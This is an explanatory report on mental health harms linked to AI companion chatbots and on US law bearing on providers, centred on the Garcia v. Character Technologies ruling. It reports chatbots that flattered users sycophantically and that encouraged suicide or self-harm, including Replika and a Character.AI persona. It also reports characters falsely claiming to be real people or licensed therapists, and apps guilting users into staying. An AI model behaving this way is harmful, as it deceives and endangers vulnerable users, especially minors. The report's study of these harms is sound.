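# Mental Health Harms from AI Chatbots and the Legal Duties of AI Companion Providers in the United States

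## Companion chatbots, the harms at issue and the legal terms needed

A companion chatbot is an AI chatbot that sustains a human-like personal or emotional relationship with its user. On apps such as Replika and Character.AI, a user picks or designs a character and talks with it, sometimes for years, as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, handles many tasks, from web searches to computer code, and some people also use it for company or support. The company that offers a chatbot to the public is its provider (statutes also use "operator" or "deployer").

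Since 2024, families have sued providers of both kinds of chatbot over deaths and psychiatric crises. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature.

### Where the line between the two kinds falls

JCOTS defines companion chatbots as AI "designed and marketed specifically to offer emotional support or social interaction". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines them by use and includes any AI system that provides companionship to a person, whatever its designer intended. State statutes fall at different points between these two definitions.

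The choice matters because much AI companionship comes from products that aren't sold as companions. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the favourite, at 78%. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support use a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is not meaningful for policy. Its evidence is mixed, though, because it also reports a study in which companion chatbots handled adolescents' mental health emergencies much worse than general-purpose ones did.

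### How a language model comes to act as a companion

Both kinds of chatbot run on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. After this training, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then take several further steps to make it resemble a friend.

The provider first gives the model a persona. The simplest method is to write a standing instruction that describes a character (name, temperament, history, relationship to the user), which the software places before every conversation. The model then continues the text as that character plausibly would. Developers can also use sample dialogues to train the model to speak in the character's manner. JCOTS notes that makers of general-purpose chatbots also do this "persona" or "character" training.

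A companion app gives a character memory by storing earlier messages, or summaries of them, and adding the relevant ones to the text the language model processes before it replies. The app does this because the model does not by itself retain one conversation for the next. With the stored messages, a character can ask on Thursday about the job interview the user mentioned on Monday.

Developers also train chatbots on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to score any answer by how much people would like it, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. The score measures preference, so accuracy and the user's long-term good count only as far as the people comparing answers notice and reward them. Because people tend to like agreement and praise,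 this training produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user whether or not the user is right. JCOTS points to research in which models trained to be more sycophantic also made more errors.

Chatbots' human-like manner similarly comes from text that humans wrote, and designers often strengthen it. Chatbots use "I", express simulated emotions and appear to confide. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested several companion apps. Its *Social AI Companions* reports that the characters often claimed to be "real", to have feelings, and to eat or sleep.

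Providers can add engagement features, which are design choices that make conversations longer or more frequent. JCOTS lists follow-up questions and teasers at the end of a reply, expressions of sadness when the user tries to leave, and rewards for daily logins. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that commercial incentives and training aimed at engagement contribute to many harmful traits, but say these links still need testing. The makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly pursued engagement. JCOTS has found little evidence so far that particular features cause harm across the population, and it adds that the same features can help. For example, a warm, patient reply may give an anxious person room to think.

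### How many people use chatbots this way

National surveys give figures from 4% to 72%, mostly because they asked different groups different questions. For the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teenagers. Common Sense Media published *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). A team at the research institute RAND and its partners published two surveys in medical journals: *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Pediatrics).

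| Survey | Sample and fieldwork | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Do you ever use AI chatbots "for emotional support or advice"? "For companionship"? | 10% and 4% of all adults |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Have you ever used AI chatbots to "get emotional support or advice"? For "casual conversation"? | 12% and 16% of all teenagers |
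| Robb and Mann | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 children aged 9–17, March 2026 | How often do you use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems"? | 37% of those who use AI have done so |
| McBain and colleagues (2025) | 1,058 people aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Whether they had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
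| McBain and colleagues (2026) | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Whether they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

The 72% figure needs the most caution. It includes teenagers who had tried an AI companion only once, and Robb and Mann defined the term broadly. They told respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters", that chatting about one's day is a typical use, and that ChatGPT or Claude counts if someone uses it as a companion. When the same teenagers described how they use or view AI companions, 12% chose emotional or mental health support (the same share that Pew found), 9% chose a friend or best friend, and 8% chose romantic or flirtatious interactions. The sample is also weaker than Pew's because 341 of the 1,060 respondents came from a panel without random recruitment, according to EMARKETER's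 *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). The publisher, Common Sense Media, also backs a legal ban on these products for minors in its announcement of the results, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than among older adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that only 3% of adults use Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. JCOTS reports that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, but it appears to have added Pew's 10% and 4% together, which would double-count anyone who answered yes to both.

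The two RAND surveys suggest that use grew, but the comparison between them is imperfect. The later paper dates the first survey to 2024, while the earlier paper puts its fieldwork in February and March 2025, about eight months before the follow-up, and the question changed slightly in between. The increase was in occasional use. Among those who had sought such advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, but these frequent users made up a little over 8% of all young people in both surveys. About nine in ten users in each survey found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though McBain and colleagues caution that flattery may partly explain this. In the second survey, 63.3% of the young people who had sought such advice had told nobody.

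### The harms

Emotional dependence is a strong need for the chatbot, with distress when it disappears or changes, and often withdrawal from other people. Heavy use alone does not establish it. Common Sense Media found that 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, thought a month without it would be hard, but the question also covered homework tools and search summaries. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. The survey cannot show whether AI made children lonely or lonely children sought it out.

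A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Delusions worsen when a chatbot affirms or builds on them, whether or not the person has a history of psychotic illness. The press often uses the phrase "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey article on AI and mental health support, refers more cautiously to users who "reportedly develop psychosis-like symptoms".

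Suicide and self-harm are the gravest harms. Self-harm means deliberate injury to oneself, with or without an intention to die, and suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. A chatbot might contribute by encouraging the act, describing a method, discouraging the user from telling someone, or simply continuing to chat. A crisis protocol is a provider's procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help, such as the 988 crisis line. Some protections for minors depend on age assurance, which covers any method of learning a user's age, including self-declaration, estimates from behaviour or a face, and identity documents.

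For each of these harms, it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. A 2023 federal survey cited by McBain and colleagues found that 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide, so a product with many teenage users will have suicidal users whether or not it affects them. Knox and colleagues define harm by whether people end up worse off than they would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Courts consider similar questions when they assess causation and defective design, respectively.

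### The legal tools

Negligence is the most general claim. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a jar of oil breaks in a supermarket and the staff leave it there for an hour. The shop owes its customers a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause them foreseeable harm, and it breaches that duty by leaving the oil on the floor. If a customer slips and breaks a hip, the broken hip is the damage, and the breach caused it if the customer would not otherwise have fallen. The injury must also be a foreseeable kind of result, with no independent event that breaks the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such an event, with exceptions, for example where a hospital or jail had custody of a person it knew to be at risk.

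Product liability law covers harm from defective products. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous, as with a space heater that stays on after it tips over. Some states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, others ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at acceptable cost, and some use both tests. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that warnings were missing or inadequate, as when a drain cleaner's label does not mention that mixing it with bleach produces poisonous gas. Many states apply strict liability to at least some of these claims, which means the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless. These claims require a product, and whether a chatbot is one became an early point of dispute.

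A wrongful-death statute lets close relatives or the estate sue when the injured person has died. If a truck driver runs a red light and kills a cyclist, the cyclist's husband can claim for lost income and companionship, but he still has to prove an underlying wrong, such as the driver's negligence.

Consumer-protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a pill as clinically proven to restore memory, when no trial has shown this, deceives its customers even if the pill injures nobody. A practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these bans. Many state statutes also contain a private right of action, which lets injured people sue on their own. The federal robocall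 law, for example, has one that lets a person who receives an illegal call sue the caller. The federal statute that the FTC enforces does not contain a private right of action.

Providers have two main defences that concern speech. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says that no online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A restaurant owner can therefore sue the customer who posted a false review, but not the website that hosted it. The protection does not apply when the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. It is therefore uncertain whether Section 230 covers chatbot replies, since the provider's own model generates them.

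The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds government at every level but not private companies. It can also defeat a private lawsuit, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the father of a dead marine could not collect damages from people who had picketed near his son's funeral with hateful signs. The amendment does not protect fraud, true threats or incitement to imminent lawless action. Governments also have more room to require plain factual disclosures from businesses than to restrict speech because of its content.

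Most of the claims arise under state law. State courts developed negligence and much of product liability, and state legislatures wrote the wrongful-death statutes. Consumer-protection law is both state and federal. Section 230 is a federal statute, and the First Amendment is part of the federal Constitution. Valid federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. For example, a 1978 federal statute bars states from regulating airline fares.

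## Before 2024: the first companion apps and the first reported harms

### From ELIZA to companion apps

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, "the very first chatbot" according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each message for keywords and turned the user's words into a question, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

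In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk with his program ELIZA alone, even though she had watched him work on it for months. He wrote that brief use of a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He used "delusional" loosely, and his evidence was anecdotal.

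Replika made a consumer business out of this tendency. Eugenia Kuyda's company, Luka, launched it in 2017, after she had built a chatbot in memory of a friend who died (PC Gamer, *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*). Early versions relied heavily on scripts, and Luka later added a language model. By its own count, the company had 2 million users and 250,000 paying subscribers, according to the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Other published counts range from 10 million to almost 25 million, probably because some include everyone who ever signed up. For $69.99 a year, a subscriber could make the chatbot a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. Replika's former head of AI told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual role-play once it saw that this sold subscriptions. Kuyda denied that Replika had lured users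 with promises of sex.

Chai and Character.AI let users make characters for other users to chat with. William Beauchamp, a former trader, launched Chai in 2021 as a feed of characters that users swipe through. In 2023 the company began paying cash prizes to outside developers whose models scored well on user engagement. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on chatbots at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Many of its characters imitate celebrities or fictional figures. According to Tong, the site had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from under 10,000 several months earlier, and investors soon valued the company at about $1 billion.

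### What the first studies of Replika users found

From the start, some people used these apps because they were lonely. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had started using the app to combat loneliness, and five said they wanted help with problems such as anxiety or depression.

In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues looked for harm in posts on Replika's Reddit forum. They searched for words such as "lonely", "therapist" or "suicidal" and kept 582 relevant posts by 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They used grounded theory, labelling what happened in each post and building their categories from the labels, without a hypothesis fixed in advance. Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and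 some posts contained both.

The analysis centred on emotional dependence. Users stayed attached to Replika even when it distressed them. Unlike people dependent on social media, many also believed that the chatbot had needs and that they had a duty to meet them. The app encouraged this belief by sending messages that said it was lonely and had missed the user. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined the chatbot sitting by its phone. Another deleted a Replika that "began to cry" when told of the plan, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

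Laestadius and colleagues also found dangerous replies to people in crisis. Users posted screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. When one user asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, the chatbot agreed. Yet several users who described themselves as suicidal wrote that Replika had helped them, and one called it a "lifeline". Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found the app. In Scientific American, Laestadius said that users may come to depend on the chatbot because it is always available to validate their feelings.

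Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, reported more benefit. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people randomly selected from a list of Replika users and gave each respondent a $20 gift card. On a standard scale, 90% of respondents were lonely, including 43% who were severely or very severely lonely. About 63% described at least one benefit, such as company, something like therapy, or a positive life change. Among the large majority who did not mention suicide, 23% said Replika had stimulated their human relationships, 8% said it had displaced them, and the rest did not say.

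Thirty respondents, or 3%, wrote unprompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The article's abstract describes this as halting "suicidal ideation", a weaker claim. Seven of the 30 reported depression, a much higher share than among the other respondents. According to Maples and colleagues, Replika at the time referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords about depression, suicide or abuse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the screenshots Laestadius and colleagues collected, which are at least several months older. However, a keyword filter can also miss what a user means.

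Both samples were self-selected. Laestadius and colleagues studied people who chose to post on one forum, and their search terms favoured posts about illness and distress. Maples and colleagues invited users at random, but those users decided whether to answer. The one-month minimum also excluded anyone who had quit early, perhaps after a bad experience, and a survey cannot reach users who have died. The 3% therefore does not estimate how many Replika users the app has saved, and the counts of 218 and 144 posts do not show that harm is more common than benefit. Neither study included a comparable group of non-users, and some of the 30 students might have turned to a friend or a crisis line if Replika had not existed.

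Samples like these can show that an experience occurs and suggest how it comes about. Such findings have some value in court as evidence that harm was foreseeable, because from December 2022 any provider could read in an academic journal that a companion chatbot had endorsed suicide to a user and that some users could not bring themselves to leave their chatbots.

### Italy's order and the loss of erotic role-play

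Italy's data protection authority took the first known regulatory action against a companion chatbot on 2 February 2023, when it ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In practice, this meant closing Replika there. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cited press tests that had found risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users even when they said they were minors. Luka's terms barred children under 13 and required parental permission up to 18, but nothing enforced them. The authority added that the features Luka advertised for improving mood and calming anxiety could increase the danger to vulnerable users, because they affected a person's mood.

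The legal basis was the European Union's general data protection law, so Italy needed no statute on chatbots. The authority found that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using children's data, since Italian law does not let children make such a contract. In June 2023 it suspended the ban on six conditions, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to add an age gate at registration, stop a rejected minor from entering a new birth date, and draw up a plan to keep under-18s out. In May 2025 the authority announced a €5 million fine in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI*, and described the age checks then in use as still deficient. Luka appealed. In July 2026 the authority fined Character.AI's operator €158,000, partly over its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* (2026).

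Within days of the February 2023 order, Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play with users everywhere, without notice. Chatbots that had flirted for years now changed the subject. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. He told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self" and that he could not tell anyone around him that he was grieving. Moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

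Accounts differ on why Luka made the change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a response to the Italian order. (Julian De Freitas, a Harvard marketing researcher, is not the Character.AI founder.) Kuyda told Tong that the order had nothing to do with it and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. But on 31 March Luka listed its limits on sexual conversations among the measures it reported to the Italian authority in connection with the order.

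De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share stayed high for nearly a month. It had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, nor did it rise after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the increase. The counts measure only the tone of posts. They are not diagnoses, and they cannot separate grief from customers' anger at losing something they had paid for.

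Two surveys by the same team suggest that users were attached to Replika itself, not only to the lost feature. In the first, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with the chatbot above their relationship with a close friend for closeness and satisfaction, but not above their relationship with a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined permanently losing different things and rated how much they would mourn each one from 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite app, car or game character. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, where devoted users gather.

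Luka partly reversed the change on 24 March by letting users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. "For many of you, this abrupt change was incredibly hurtful," Kuyda wrote in the announcement. TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back* quotes a longer passage.

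Laestadius and colleagues found a similar wave of distress earlier, in late 2020, when Luka moved free features behind a paywall. Some users who could not afford to pay wrote of self-harm and suicidality. The two episodes are fair evidence that changing a companion can hurt the people attached to it. This makes safety rules harder to design, because a restriction that protects children or new users may distress those who already depend on the product.

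### A death in Belgium and a prediction about delusions

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two who had grown increasingly anxious about climate change. He had talked intensively for six weeks with Eliza, the default character on Chai. This Eliza ran on a modern language model and shared only a name with Weizenbaum's program, although Maples and colleagues cite the case as that of "a man using ELIZA". His widow alleged that he would still be alive without these conversations. He was already in distress, and the published reports cannot establish what he would have done without them.

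Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation called the death a serious precedent. Chai added a notice beneath the chat for conversations that turned to unsafe topics, but a Vice journalist who tested the app found that it would still provide suicide methods on request. A group that included AI researchers filed complaints with two Belgian authorities that August, and an investigation of Chai began in July 2024.

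In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that a conversation with a chatbot feels like one with a person even though the user knows that no person is there, and that this contradiction may feed delusional thinking. Users also cannot see how the program arrives at its answers, which leaves room for suspicion. In one of his invented examples, a person concludes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. In another, a person believes that a night of chatting has produced a plan to save the planet. Østergaard had no patients to report, so the editorial was a hypothesis. Clinical evidence came later, mostly from 2025 onwards.

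### Why no US rule addressed these apps

American regulators had no equivalent of the law that Italy used, because the United States has no general federal data protection statute. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 covers only children under 13, and only on services that are directed at children or whose operators actually know that a user is a child. A general-audience app whose operator never asked for users' ages could therefore fall outside the act. Since 2019, California had required bots to disclose that they were bots, but only where the deception was meant to sell something or influence a vote.

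Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims. In 2016 Congress excluded software from this definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. An app that claims to treat depression may therefore need the FDA's permission before it goes on sale, while one that offers company or helps people relax generally does not.

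Providers sold companion apps as entertainment or wellness products, which kept them on the unregulated side of this line, sometimes narrowly. Laestadius and colleagues quote an App Store description that marketed Replika to people "going through depression, anxiety, or a rough patch" but offered them a listener rather than treatment. By the time Maples and colleagues ran their survey, clinical psychologists had written scripts for the app's therapeutic conversations. Kuyda later described Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026).

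Professional licensing law left a similar gap. States forbid unlicensed people to practise psychology or call themselves psychologists, and can revoke the licence of a therapist who harms a patient. Legislatures wrote these laws for human practitioners. A software company that employed no therapists and called its product a friend had no licence for a state to revoke, and it was doubtful whether a chatbot's conversation counted as practising psychology.

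General laws on negligence, product liability and consumer protection applied to companion apps. But these laws are mostly enforced after an injury, when someone sues or an official investigates. Before 2024, no American family was publicly known to have sued over a death linked to a companion chatbot.

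## October 2024 to May 2025: the Garcia case and whether a chatbot is a product

On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It was the first publicly known American lawsuit over a death linked to a companion chatbot. Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2024). In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

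### What Garcia alleged

No court tested Garcia's account. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Conway summarised it from the complaint Garcia had amended in November 2024.

According to Garcia, Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked with a range of characters, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character Daenerys Targaryen and could not go a single day without her. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

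Sewell's parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character he would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home right away, the reply urged him to do so. He died that day. Garcia alleged that Sewell was not mature enough to understand that the character was not real.

She blamed the app's design for this. Characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. An ellipsis appeared while a reply was on its way, as if someone were typing.

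Her case against Google rested on the company's history with the founders. They had worked at Google on a conversational language model named LaMDA, which the company refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November. Google began supplying their startup with cloud computing in May 2023, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehire both founders. Garcia alleged "upon information and belief" that the founders had left to build the product outside Google's rules. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they believe but cannot yet prove. A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that Google had access to Character.AI's underlying models but not to its products or data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*.

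Garcia brought product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, along with claims for negligence, wrongful death, the loss of her son's companionship, and violations of Florida's consumer-protection statute. She also claimed negligence per se (breach of a protective statute, which is treated as negligence in itself), unjust enrichment from Sewell's subscription fees and data, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She asked the court for damages and for an order requiring content filters, warnings to minors and parents, and limits on training models with minors' data. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

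### What a refusal to dismiss decides

In January 2025, the defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. Character Technologies' lawyers wrote that the relief Garcia wanted "would impose liability for expressive content", and Google and Alphabet denied any role in the death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

A defendant who files such a motion argues that the plaintiff would lose even if her facts were right. The judge hears no witnesses, assumes the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, but she did not decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether Google knew of a defect or whether a chatbot caused a death. Garcia still had to prove those things. The defendants could also have asked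 for summary judgment, in which a judge looks at the evidence both sides have gathered and rules without a trial if no important fact is in dispute.

The order also does not bind other judges, even in the same district, though they may find it persuasive. A federal appeals court could have set a precedent on the First Amendment question for the trial courts below it. Product liability is a matter of state law, and the Florida Supreme Court has final authority over Florida law.

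A defendant usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal a refusal to dismiss. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that was not a party to the case, thought the First Amendment question was too important to wait. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to permit an immediate appeal and warned that delay would discourage expression. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on the question.

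### When the app counts as a product

The defendants argued that strict product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. The Florida Supreme Court has adopted a widely used statement of the law that does not define "product" but gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. A federal court in Connecticut, for example, rejected a product liability claim from a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Conway contrasted this with a Florida trial court's ruling on the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the alleged fault lay in how the app worked, not in any idea it expressed.

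Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expression within it. The conversations still mattered because the harm came about through them, and in her view they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

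The best argument for this approach is that many features of an app are separate from its message. A company can add an age check or a reporting button without changing what the chatbot says. The usual reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable also apply: the company controls the design, profits from it and is better placed than a teenager's parents to find the danger. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly in 2023, when she allowed some product claims against social media companies because the alleged defects resembled those of tangible goods.

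Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the distinction. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability covers physical goods and never online services. He also sees no real line between design and expression, because developers express themselves through design and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages.

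Goldman's objection to the line is strongest for the human mannerisms. A character's "Uhm" is a design choice but also part of the text the user reads, and Conway did not explain why it belonged with design. She stretched the category further in her discussion of Google, where she accepted the language model's human-like nature as an alleged defect. Garcia's lawyers welcomed a broad reading. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product, which is broader than Conway's holding on the app.

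The missing age check is easier to classify as design, but its connection to Sewell's death is harder to establish. He was 14 and the app was then rated for ages 12 and up, so a check that enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to show that a safer product would have kept him out or given him a restricted version.

### Duty of care and failure to warn

Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on whether Character.AI was a product, but she had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida recognises the custody exception for suicide, but her lawyers conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of him. They argued instead that Character Technologies owed a duty because it controlled an app that targeted minors. Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

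She found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that people whose activities create a general and foreseeable risk to others must reduce it or take sufficient precautions. For this duty to apply, the defendants must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and Conway concluded that they had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app to the public.

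This reasoning does not depend on whether a provider markets its chatbot as a companion, so a plaintiff could also use it against a company that knew its general-purpose chatbot posed similar dangers. But duty is only the first element of negligence, and the defendants could still have argued at trial that they had taken reasonable care, or that Sewell's existing difficulties explained his death.

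On failure to warn, the defendants objected that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings. Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead such a habit. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, and that was enough. Proof would have been harder, because in Florida a plaintiff who ignores a warning, or already knows the danger, generally loses this claim. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since her son was the user. That depends on where the company put it, because a parent might never see a notice inside a chat but could see an age rating in an app store.

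### Google's liability

Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first treats Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged substantial participation by Google. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised processors Google supplied. Alleging only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made publicly available, would not have been enough.

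The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway based the knowledge element on alleged internal reports about LaMDA's dangers, including a concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". She cited the cloud services as the substantial help. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Twitter did not aid terrorists by running a platform open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

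Goldman thinks the component ruling threatens any company that lets others build on its language model, because the company might become strictly liable for their products. He fears such companies would close their models to outside developers. The order does not go quite that far, because Conway relied on Google's alleged involvement in this particular product. Goldman's doubts about the knowledge finding are more persuasive. Google's concerns dated from 2021 and were about a model it had not released, and Conway could not yet consider evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had done since then to fix the problems.

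### The smaller claims

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts require outrageous conduct, and in Conway's earlier rulings that had typically meant offensive physical contact. All of Sewell's interactions took place on his phone or other devices. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present when it happened. Conway did not allow Garcia to rewrite the claim.

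The consumer-protection claim survived because Garcia had identified characters that insisted they were real people and others that claimed to be mental health professionals. She had not alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, so Conway relied on Sewell's alleged belief that the characters were real. Goldman replies that a character's claim to be human is part of the fiction rather than marketing.

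Conway also allowed the unjust enrichment claim, since she could not yet tell whether access to the app was a fair exchange for Sewell's data. The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts live online for a viewer under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could count as such a simulation, and Conway left that question for later.

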